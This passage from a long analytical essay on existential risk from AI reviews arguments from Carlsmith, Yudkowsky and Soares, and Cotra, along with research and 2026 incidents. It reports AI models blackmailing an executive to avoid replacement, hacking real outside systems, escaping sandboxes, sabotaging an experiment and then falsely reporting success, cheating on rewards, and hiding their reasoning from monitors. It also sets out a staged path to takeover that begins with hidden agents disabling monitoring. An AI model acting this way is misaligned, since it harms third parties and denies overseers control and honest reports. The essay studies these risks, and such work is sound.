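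No event has yet tested the fifth premise. Carlsmith gave it a 40% probability because a trillion dollars of damage is very far from the defeat of humanity, and because an incident on that scale could provoke a worldwide response. The sixth premise is mostly a question of ethics. Carlsmith allowed a 5% chance that it is false because AI systems that took power might create a good future.

The fourth premise also has a gap that matters more now than it did in 2021. It covers only systems that people have chosen to put into use, but most of the July agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Carlsmith knew that a system might come into use by accident, which is one reason to treat the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound.

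The figures are not robust. Carlsmith's total ranged from about 1% with low values for every premise to about 40% with high values. Using many premises may also make the total too low, because people hesitate to put any single one near 100%. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises and again got about 5%, but by then was used to thinking in terms of the original six. A reader commenting on the online version, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, objected that 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident.

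### The stronger claim of Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that exceeds people at nearly every mental task) with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In their view, developers cannot choose what AI systems will end up wanting, because they grow the systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. A superintelligence would almost certainly want things that do not require living people, and it would be able to defeat anyone who tried to stop it. Even if it did not hate people, it would take the energy and materials they need and use them for something else.

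Yudkowsky and Soares differ from Carlsmith partly because they ask a different question. They assume that someone has built a superintelligence, whereas Carlsmith's systems need only beat the best humans at some important tasks. But a large disagreement remains. Even if the first three premises are true, Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply only about a 25% chance of catastrophe, while Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance near 100% for a superintelligence.

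Carlsmith differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly over whether people can learn from failures. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure and that people will contain them, fix the problem and tighten the rules. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on systems too weak to take over may not work on the first one strong enough to do so, and that nobody would survive to correct the mistake.

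According to *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares also objected that Carlsmith's method treats catastrophe as something that happens only if a series of things all go wrong, when it might be more natural to ask how many separate things could cause it. This choice of framing affects the answer. A 2% risk each year, for example, adds up to about 45% over 30 years. The review makes a related complaint, that Carlsmith asks how the world might avoid catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

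That criticism is a good reason to treat 5% as too low, but it does not justify near-certainty. The July attack supports the claim that training can produce goals nobody chose. Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that nearly every future method of training or containment will fail, and the attack is weak evidence for that.

### Cotra's path from a hidden deployment to takeover

Carlsmith lists ways in which AI systems might gain power but does not follow a single takeover from start to finish. Yudkowsky and Soares do so in the middle part of their book, where an imaginary AI called Sable escapes its developer's control and takes over. They offer the story as an illustration, and their argument does not depend on it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July attack, described a route to takeover that begins with agents much like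 the ones in July. The first step is a *rogue deployment*, METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

1. Agents inside an AI company gain the same access as an employee. They start new agents that no person has launched and turn off the monitoring. Their aim may be as petty as getting help to cheat on a test.
2. The new agents hide. They use a small share of the company's computing, enough for perhaps 100 to 10,000 agents. They read staff messages for signs of suspicion and interfere with the tools that could expose them.
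3. The company keeps training new models, perhaps every few weeks. The hidden agents send each new model instructions for joining them, or tamper with its training data to make it loyal.
4. Staff hand over more and more of the company's research to AI systems. The hidden group has influence over many of these systems, so it gains influence over how the company builds the next ones.
5. Governments and armies come to rely on the company's models for planning, drones and robots. The group can then take physical power as well.

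Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the start of this path. Cotra thinks a covert and persistent rogue deployment will quite likely be possible within six months, if it isn't already, unless companies greatly improve their security. The forecast is about what agents will be able to do, not whether they will do it. Cotra gives no such timeframe for the later steps and is very unsure when AI systems will outperform human experts across the board.

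Earlier evidence supports the forecast. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company could withdraw without public notice, so the arrangement was a weak check on a company with something to hide. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. In July, agents on Hugging Face's servers built a group of programs that restarted itself across 11 machines. Deleting the individual programs would not have stopped the group, according to Hugging Face's technical report, which Patel quotes.

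The evidence that agents would hide from people is weaker. The agents that gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July were so conspicuous that the company's security staff soon shut them down. Cotra finds this only mildly comforting. The July agents put enormous effort into fooling an automated scorer because a research paper had led them to expect one. Cotra thinks they would probably have worked just as hard to fool people if the paper had described human checkers.

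The third step has only a weak precedent. In July, agents found and used material left behind by earlier agents running a different model. Nobody has shown that a hidden group can win over successive generations of models, and the last two steps have not happened. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step in such a pathway does not automatically support the whole, and that applies here. A company could also interrupt Cotra's path at many points, for instance by rebuilding its servers from scratch or by checking a model's training data on machines that its agents cannot reach.

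### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

The risk of losing control would be greater if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that the agents doing this work could sabotage safety measures or set up an unauthorised deployment, and that dangerous abilities could grow more quickly.

Several recent findings suggest that the automation of AI research is well under way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast in public models and becoming harder to measure. Cotra describes the same difficulty with tests in general, because models soon solve all the solvable tasks and the impossible ones usually reveal little. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated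 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's models as of 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI will be able to do research and development entirely on its own before 2029 at over 60% (X-Risk Daily, *Anthropic co-founder predicts AI-assisted Nobel discovery within a year*, 2026).

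But METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Patel expects recursive self-improvement to begin in earnest only in the 2030s, and suspects that people may be misjudging how easy AI research is to automate. Carlsmith points out that a system needs more than skill to improve itself. It may need more computers, new data and slow experiments in the physical world. A system that outperforms the best individual researcher may also still fall short of a large organisation with good tools.

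Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. Researchers at METR and Anthropic had access to this evidence and were still unsure how to interpret it.

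Slower progress would help, but perhaps less than people hope. Cotra agrees that it would give staff more chances to notice a rogue deployment. But a hidden group could wait, and Cotra doubts that it would necessarily be caught just because the process took twice as long. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a good reason to secure AI companies soon, though the argument for securing them doesn't depend on it.

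### Does ability bring power?

The main objection to all these arguments is that a capable system does not automatically become a powerful one. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor develop this objection by arguing that people can limit a system's power to change the world without limiting its capabilities. Companies can restrict a system's access, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would put an AI system in charge of something important until it had proved reliable in less important jobs. They also expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

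This is a strong reply to anyone who treats takeover as the natural result of intelligence, but it is less convincing about AI companies themselves. Nobody gave the July agents access to Hugging Face, and the two have since admitted they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that, with current systems, laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests.

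Reliability in small jobs may also be misleading, since a system that understood it was being tested could behave well until it had more power. Carlsmith calls this a fairly specific kind of behaviour. The system would have to care about what happened after the test, expect to gain by waiting, and avoid giving itself away. This behaviour is therefore far from inevitable, but a good record would be poor evidence that a system meeting those conditions was safe.

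### Could friendly AI stop hostile AI?

Another hope is that people will have AI systems of their own to defend them. Carlsmith expects a world with dangerous systems to have much better ways of detecting and resisting them, some of which would use AI. Hostile systems might also compete with each other.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the investigation of the July attack tested this idea in practice and that the idea proved inadequate. One of the AI analysts that read the transcripts did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second judged that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which referred to the message board where the agents had organised the attack.

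This alarming example was a flawed test of defensive AI because the analysts ran on a general-purpose model that had taken part in the attack. The human investigators also noticed the analysts' bias. The result is a better argument for making AI defenders independent than for abandoning them. Patel thinks that copies of one model with similar instructions will tend to make similar choices, and suggests that a model with a separate origin would be more likely to report a conspiracy. Cotra doubts that freely available models could fill this role, because the leading companies' systems will be far more capable.

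Cotra also worries that a rogue deployment could sabotage the AI analysts by planting misleading text for them to read. Staff might not suspect sabotage, since the analysts often make odd mistakes anyway. These defenders therefore need protection too, and a company that waits for an incident before building them may have to do so on systems that the attackers already control.

### From computers to physical power

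Even AI agents that could break into any computer would have no hands for physical work. Carlsmith lists many obstacles to an AI gaining power. Chip factories cost billions of dollars, science requires laboratories and workers, and large projects are hard to hide. Causing human extinction would be even harder. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so Sienicki and Sienicki say that anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

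The usual reply is that AI systems could get people to do the physical work by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. Carlsmith notes that a system might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want. Cotra expects military competition to push countries to adopt AI strategists and AI-controlled drones, and later robots in factories and on building sites. An AI system would not need to break into machines that people had already connected to it.

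Both sides can be right about different periods. AI systems' lack of physical power is the best reason to doubt that they will take over the world in the next year or two, because they would still depend on people to run power stations and replace broken hardware. That dependence will shrink as automation spreads. Patel's guesses for when robotics will be widespread range from the 2030s to the 2040s.

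It offers less protection against disasters short of takeover. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* points out that nobody knows what would happen if a similar group of agents attacked a bank, hospital or government agency. An attack on hospitals could kill people even if the agents gained control only of computers.

### What employees fear about unreleased models

The public knows little about the systems that matter most for Cotra's path, because the companies have not released them. On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been difficult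 or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

Some of these models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, investigators can no longer rely on the models' written reasoning to be honest, as they largely could in July. This would also be some of the missing evidence for the second step of Cotra's path, where agents deliberately hide from people.

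Some sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that managers would put profit first.

The article is good evidence that fear is widespread among people with unusual access to the models, but poor evidence of how dangerous the models are. The sources are unnamed, and the article does not describe any containment test in enough detail for an outsider to judge it. Two dozen people are also a small part of two large workforces, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a journalist.

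Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, has publicly put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Hubinger also said that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Some people dismissed these remarks as marketing before the company's stock-market flotation. Employees do have reasons to exaggerate their product's power, but admitting that the company has no plan would be unlikely to attract investors.

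Neither company's reply to Mills contradicted the main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

Both companies are debating a proposal to keep the most capable models for internal use. That would make them harder for criminals to misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Cotra's path is a reason to agree, since it begins inside the company with agents the public has never used.

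## Do AI systems come to have harmful values?

People who see misaligned values as the root problem start from the fact that Cotra's path to takeover works only if agents are disposed to follow it. They argue that an agent with good values would report a security hole in a company's systems instead of exploiting it, and would let people switch it off even if it could stop them. If developers could reliably build such agents, an insecure sandbox would be much less worrying. The argument depends on how often training produces bad values, which researchers learned a good deal about in 2025 and 2026.

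### How training could produce bad goals

Developers train a model to predict huge amounts of text and then shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning, which can go wrong if the reward measures the wrong thing. A coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to write good code or to cheat on the tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes two ways of cheating: ending a program early so that the tests appear to have passed, and redefining equality so that every comparison comes out true. Such cheating, known as reward hacking, is now routine. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability in *Updates on AISI's work*. OpenAI had also rewarded cheating when it trained the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

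Even an accurate reward can teach the wrong goal if two goals earn the same reward throughout training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Its answers looked right as long as the hospital was a good predictor of the illness, so more testing at the same hospitals would not have exposed the error.

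Training a model to behave badly in one narrow way can also make it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving people insecure code without warning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. A copy trained on insecure code that users had requested for a security class did not become misaligned, so the code alone was not responsible. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing what sort of person secretly puts flaws in someone else's code, and the training made it more likely to act like one.

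Betley and colleagues deliberately used bad training data, so their result might not apply to ordinary training. Hubinger (2025) and a team from Anthropic and Redwood Research came closer to normal practice. They gave a model information about reward hacks, then trained it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used for an earlier product. As they expected, the model learned to reward hack. It also began to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about malicious goals and fake agreement with its trainers' aims, and it tried to sabotage the code for the team's own paper. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. When the team told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still did it, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. This fits the idea that the model was learning what sort of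 character it was.

Anthropic (2026) obtained a similar result when it tested eight ordinary Claude models and a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to hack rewards in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The reward-hacking version attacked in 38% of runs, and the others never did. This is good evidence that rewarding a model for cheating can lead it to break into systems. The ordinary models' results are less reassuring, because one of those models, Claude Mythos 5, had already attacked real systems elsewhere.

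### Scores, survival and unfinished tasks

An agent might break into a server to raise its score, to protect itself from shutdown, or because that was the next step in a task someone had given it. The damage could be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better scoring should help in the first case but do little in the second. Clear limits should help most in the third.

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, found a way to measure how much a model pursues scores. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader (whatever scores the model's work) rewards one style of code while OpenAI's leaders prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy should write in the leaders' preferred style if the model follows the leaders, or in the style the grader rewards if it follows the grader. The measure is the difference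 in how often the two copies use a given style.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run without safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more strongly. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task. Such a model could pass every honesty test and still lie if it believed nobody was scoring honesty.

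The best-known evidence of self-preservation comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In the main scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the rate, but not to zero.

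Critics called the scenario contrived, and they were partly right. The researchers had closed off most of the harmless ways for the model to avoid replacement. The setup, with an AI, a shutdown and a compromising secret, also suggests an obvious plot, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may simply be continuing it. But an email the model sends while playing a villain can still harm the person who receives it.

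In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. They looked for new failures and found one that fits none of the three motives. In their simulation, an agent at an AI company had objected to an experiment because it might remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent, but the project's leader had overruled the agent. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and reported success. It intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Eleven other models intervened covertly only once in 220 runs, though many of them interfered openly.

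Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, because they adjusted the scenario to provoke particular models, including Gemini, which also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. Still, the case complicates the claim that good values would solve everything, because concern for other minds, usually a good value, led an agent to deceive the people it worked for. People can safely leave an agent alone with important work only if it respects their decisions even when it believes they are wrong.

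### The 2026 incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. As in the tests OpenAI was running in July, each agent had to retrieve a secret flag, this time from a fictional target. The instructions said the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and a phone number to get the email address, so it tried payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency to buy a number. Eventually it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, all apparently belonging to security companies that check new software.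 One machine leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped once it realised they were real. When Anthropic replayed that moment, however, the model usually continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

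Other companies have reported similar incidents. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites one that Meta disclosed in August, which happened while an outside firm was testing the hacking abilities of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model. It also cites Google's admission in September that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

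In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had believed them too readily. It now blames biased reasoning, meaning that the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned exercises, coordinated with each other or tried to hide anything. It also believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. That supports the security engineers' position, though Anthropic argues that its models ought to behave well when other protections fail.

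### How AISI replayed an attack on a real programmer

The most closely studied incident happened at UK AISI, which was testing Mythos 5's hacking abilities with internet access deliberately switched on and safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created several fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It had also tried to plant hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

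iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer rejected the code and that AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI accepted part of the blame. According to Cyber Daily, it had set up the exercise without an apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI did not know at first how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

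Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tried to answer that question. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", and added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real.

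They used each edited summary in two ways. In some runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator made up the results of its actions, so nobody was at risk. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the rules of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations for each of nine versions of the summary, which ranged from no clarifications to all 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. It usually stopped only after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

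Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm a real person: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

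### Was Mythos 5 merely mistaken?

In the replay, telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was not a character in an exercise changed what it said but not how it behaved. This is evidence against the most innocent explanation of the attack, that the model thought it was attacking a character. An attack caused by that false belief would have been a terrible mistake but not a sign of bad values, like an actor firing a real gun in the belief that it is a prop. But correcting the belief should then have stopped the attack, just as an actor would stop shooting on learning that the gun was real.

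Anthropic's experiments on the PyPI incident support the same conclusion. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility in its reasoning rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went outside its limits just as often, in about 45% of runs. By contrast, when researchers added clues that Opus 4.7's attack was unauthorised, its attack rate fell significantly. The method can therefore detect a mistake when there is one.

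Mythos 5's arguments were also poor. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that let the attack go ahead. But they may have missed bad arguments for the opposite conclusion, because the maintainer really was human and a bad argument for a true conclusion is easy to overlook. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, because Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

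Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish their tasks, though they say their evidence about training is indirect. Anthropic, which could examine the training itself, found no single root cause. It found milder excuses, such as that the tests would not check for a violation, in roughly 2–4% of training episodes, but these excuses did not become more common as training went on.

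None of this shows that the model meant harm. A model that correctly answers a direct question about harm may never have raised the subject while it was attacking, because the question itself draws attention to harm. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 could evidently work out that the attack was wrong, but mostly it either didn't ask whether it was or argued the problem away, which would be recklessness in a person.

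It also responded to some corrections. In the PyPI experiments, a single line stating that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of the exercise's limits made it stop immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect, and it may explain why one line worked at Anthropic while 16 clarifications failed at AISI, where they were in a long summary and the model was already about to attack. This explanation is partly a guess, because the two experiments concern different incidents.

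### Why the rates are hard to trust

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the incident was a fluke. The table compares how four Claude models behaved in these exercises and in two of Anthropic's tests.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider (AISI) | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to leave its sandbox (Anthropic) |
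|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst of the four, but the results don't support a more precise ranking. Opus 5 looks almost harmless in the first column and alarming in the second. The two tests count different acts, and Anthropic says its automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour. How often Opus 5 is found to attack outsiders depends mostly on who built the test.

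The newer models may also behave better partly because they recognise the test. Mythos 5 considered that someone might be testing its alignment in only 2% of UK AISI's exercises, while the newer Claude models considered this much more often. AISI therefore cannot say how much of the improvement is real. It had earlier explained that alignment tests need to measure what a model will do when it has the opportunity to misbehave, which is harder than measuring what it can do.

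Models also seem to behave worse when they suspect that their surroundings are fake. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model thought something around it was fake in every run with a severely harmful action. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's exercises, but in 89% of them it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It is not obviously wrong for a model to attack a person it rightly believes to be fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should still count such behaviour as evidence, because models also say they are in a simulation when they are not. That is a good reason not to excuse the behaviour automatically, but it doesn't let testers calculate how often the model would attack a real person.

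The 2025 blackmail tests are also hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it said it was in a test. A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is judging its conduct, or worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt. Making a simulation more realistic affects both beliefs at once.

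Much of this evidence also consists of models' own words, which are an unreliable guide to their motives. Mythos 5 was about twice as likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that its answer was a private note. Its reasoning was also persuasive enough to mislead one of Anthropic's AI monitors. In the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the instructions, the actions and their results.

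"Values" is a slightly misleading word for behaviour that varies so much with circumstances. The restraint of OpenAI's models depended heavily on the instructions and software around them, and a person whose honesty depended that much on a page of instructions would hardly seem to have settled values. These tendencies look more like habits triggered by particular situations. A company can easily suppress such a habit, but only after finding its trigger. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, although it noted occasional recklessness. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

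### Amodei's middle position

Months before these incidents became public, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way to think about such behaviour in the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Amodei thinks that models pick up many humanlike motives and personalities from the text they learn from, and that some of these could be dangerous in ways nobody predicted. For example, a model might decide that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to defeat everyone else. Amodei rejects the idea that AI systems will simply do what people train them to do, because models have already deceived, cheated and blackmailed in tests. He also rejects the idea that training inevitably produces systems that seek power, which he considers a vague conceptual argument that people mistake for proof.

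That example resembles what later happened when Mythos 5 treated a real programmer as a character in an exercise. The four Claude incidents fit the middle position better than either extreme. The models acted far outside what their developers intended, but Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal other than finishing the task.

Those who regard AI as a normal technology can point out that these models were running without their usual filters, in exercises that told them to hack something. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But in the company's test on ordinary software and data work, with no hacking exercise, Mythos 5 still tried to get out of its sandbox in most runs.

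Yudkowsky and Soares's argument supports a different reply, which is that varied motives offer little protection if power is useful for nearly all of them. Mythos 5 had no evident interest in money, but it looked for cryptocurrency because it needed a phone number to finish its exercise. A more capable agent with a harder task might need much more than a phone number.

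## How much of the danger comes from weak security?

Training a model to behave well achieves little if a thief can copy it and train the good behaviour away. That is one reason some people would work on security before alignment. "Security" covers several kinds of failure, and each could lead to catastrophe in a different way.

A hostile government might steal a leading model's weights, strip out the safeguards and set thousands of copies to work on attacks. A saboteur might tamper with a model or its training data so that it worked normally until a war began and then failed everywhere at once, including in hospitals, power stations and the army. A terrorist might get a public model to help with a biological weapon. AI might also find so many flaws in the software and cryptography societies depend on that attackers could shut down banks and water supplies before anyone could fix the flaws.

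### The case for protecting model weights

Theft of weights gets the most attention because it would undo a careful developer's other safeguards. A developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban users only while the model runs on machines under the developer's control. RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that a thief would need little more than the model's basic design and enough computing power to run it. Running it would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or fragments of words), whereas training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. RAND also noted that one or possibly two leading models had already leaked and could not be recovered.

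Theft is also a familiar problem. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from bribery to armed break-ins, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other targets. A company can defend against theft without understanding its models' values. Security is also easier to check than values, because an inspector can count the people with access to the weights, while a test of a model's values may be unreliable if the model detects that it is being tested.

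This last advantage is smaller than it sounds. RAND says that judging which real systems meet a given standard is challenging and even controversial, and that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years. An inspector who confirms that a company has installed its defences still can't confirm that nobody has got past them.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the current vocabulary comes from the same report. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND's researchers defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one below. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

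| Level | Attacks it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Multifactor authentication; a log of who has had access |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Weights kept on servers and off staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal staff | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
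| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except when in use for customers; eight independent layers |

Some of these measures work because model weights are large. A leading model already took up terabytes in 2024, so a strict limit on outgoing data could make secretly copying one impractically slow. Some of the experts thought this limit would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought it would be ineffective and would badly hamper legitimate work.

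They disagreed even more about the top two levels. Some believed the measures in SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

SL5 is still mainly a goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt at detailed requirements. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers behind the RAND report propose a national sprint to reach SL5.

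Outsiders cannot easily find out which RAND security level a company meets. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives a personal estimate because the answer is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement in December 2026 that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not say what standard it now met. Similar names add to the confusion. Anthropic activated "AI Safety Level 3" protections when it released Claude Opus 4, but that level belongs to the company's own policy and is not RAND's SL3.

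Outside reviews have not filled the gap. METR's investigation of the July attack, for instance, did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The attack itself provides some indirect evidence, since OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's research clusters. An agent that runs on a company's machines is in much the same position as a disloyal employee, and an SL3 system should withstand insiders. The attack does not show that the agents could have copied the weights of OpenAI's best models, which may have had better protection, but it is a reason not to take strong security for granted.

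### Copying a model without stealing its weights

Even if a model's weights were perfectly protected, others could still copy its abilities. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Anthropic says that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that it does not inherit the original model's safeguards.

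Anthropic is accusing commercial rivals, so it is not a neutral source. But its account suggests that defences can work. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, reportedly gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model because of the model's safeguards. It then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model, which Z.ai's staff thought had weaker safeguards. Good security at one company may therefore do little if a competitor with a similar model neglects it.

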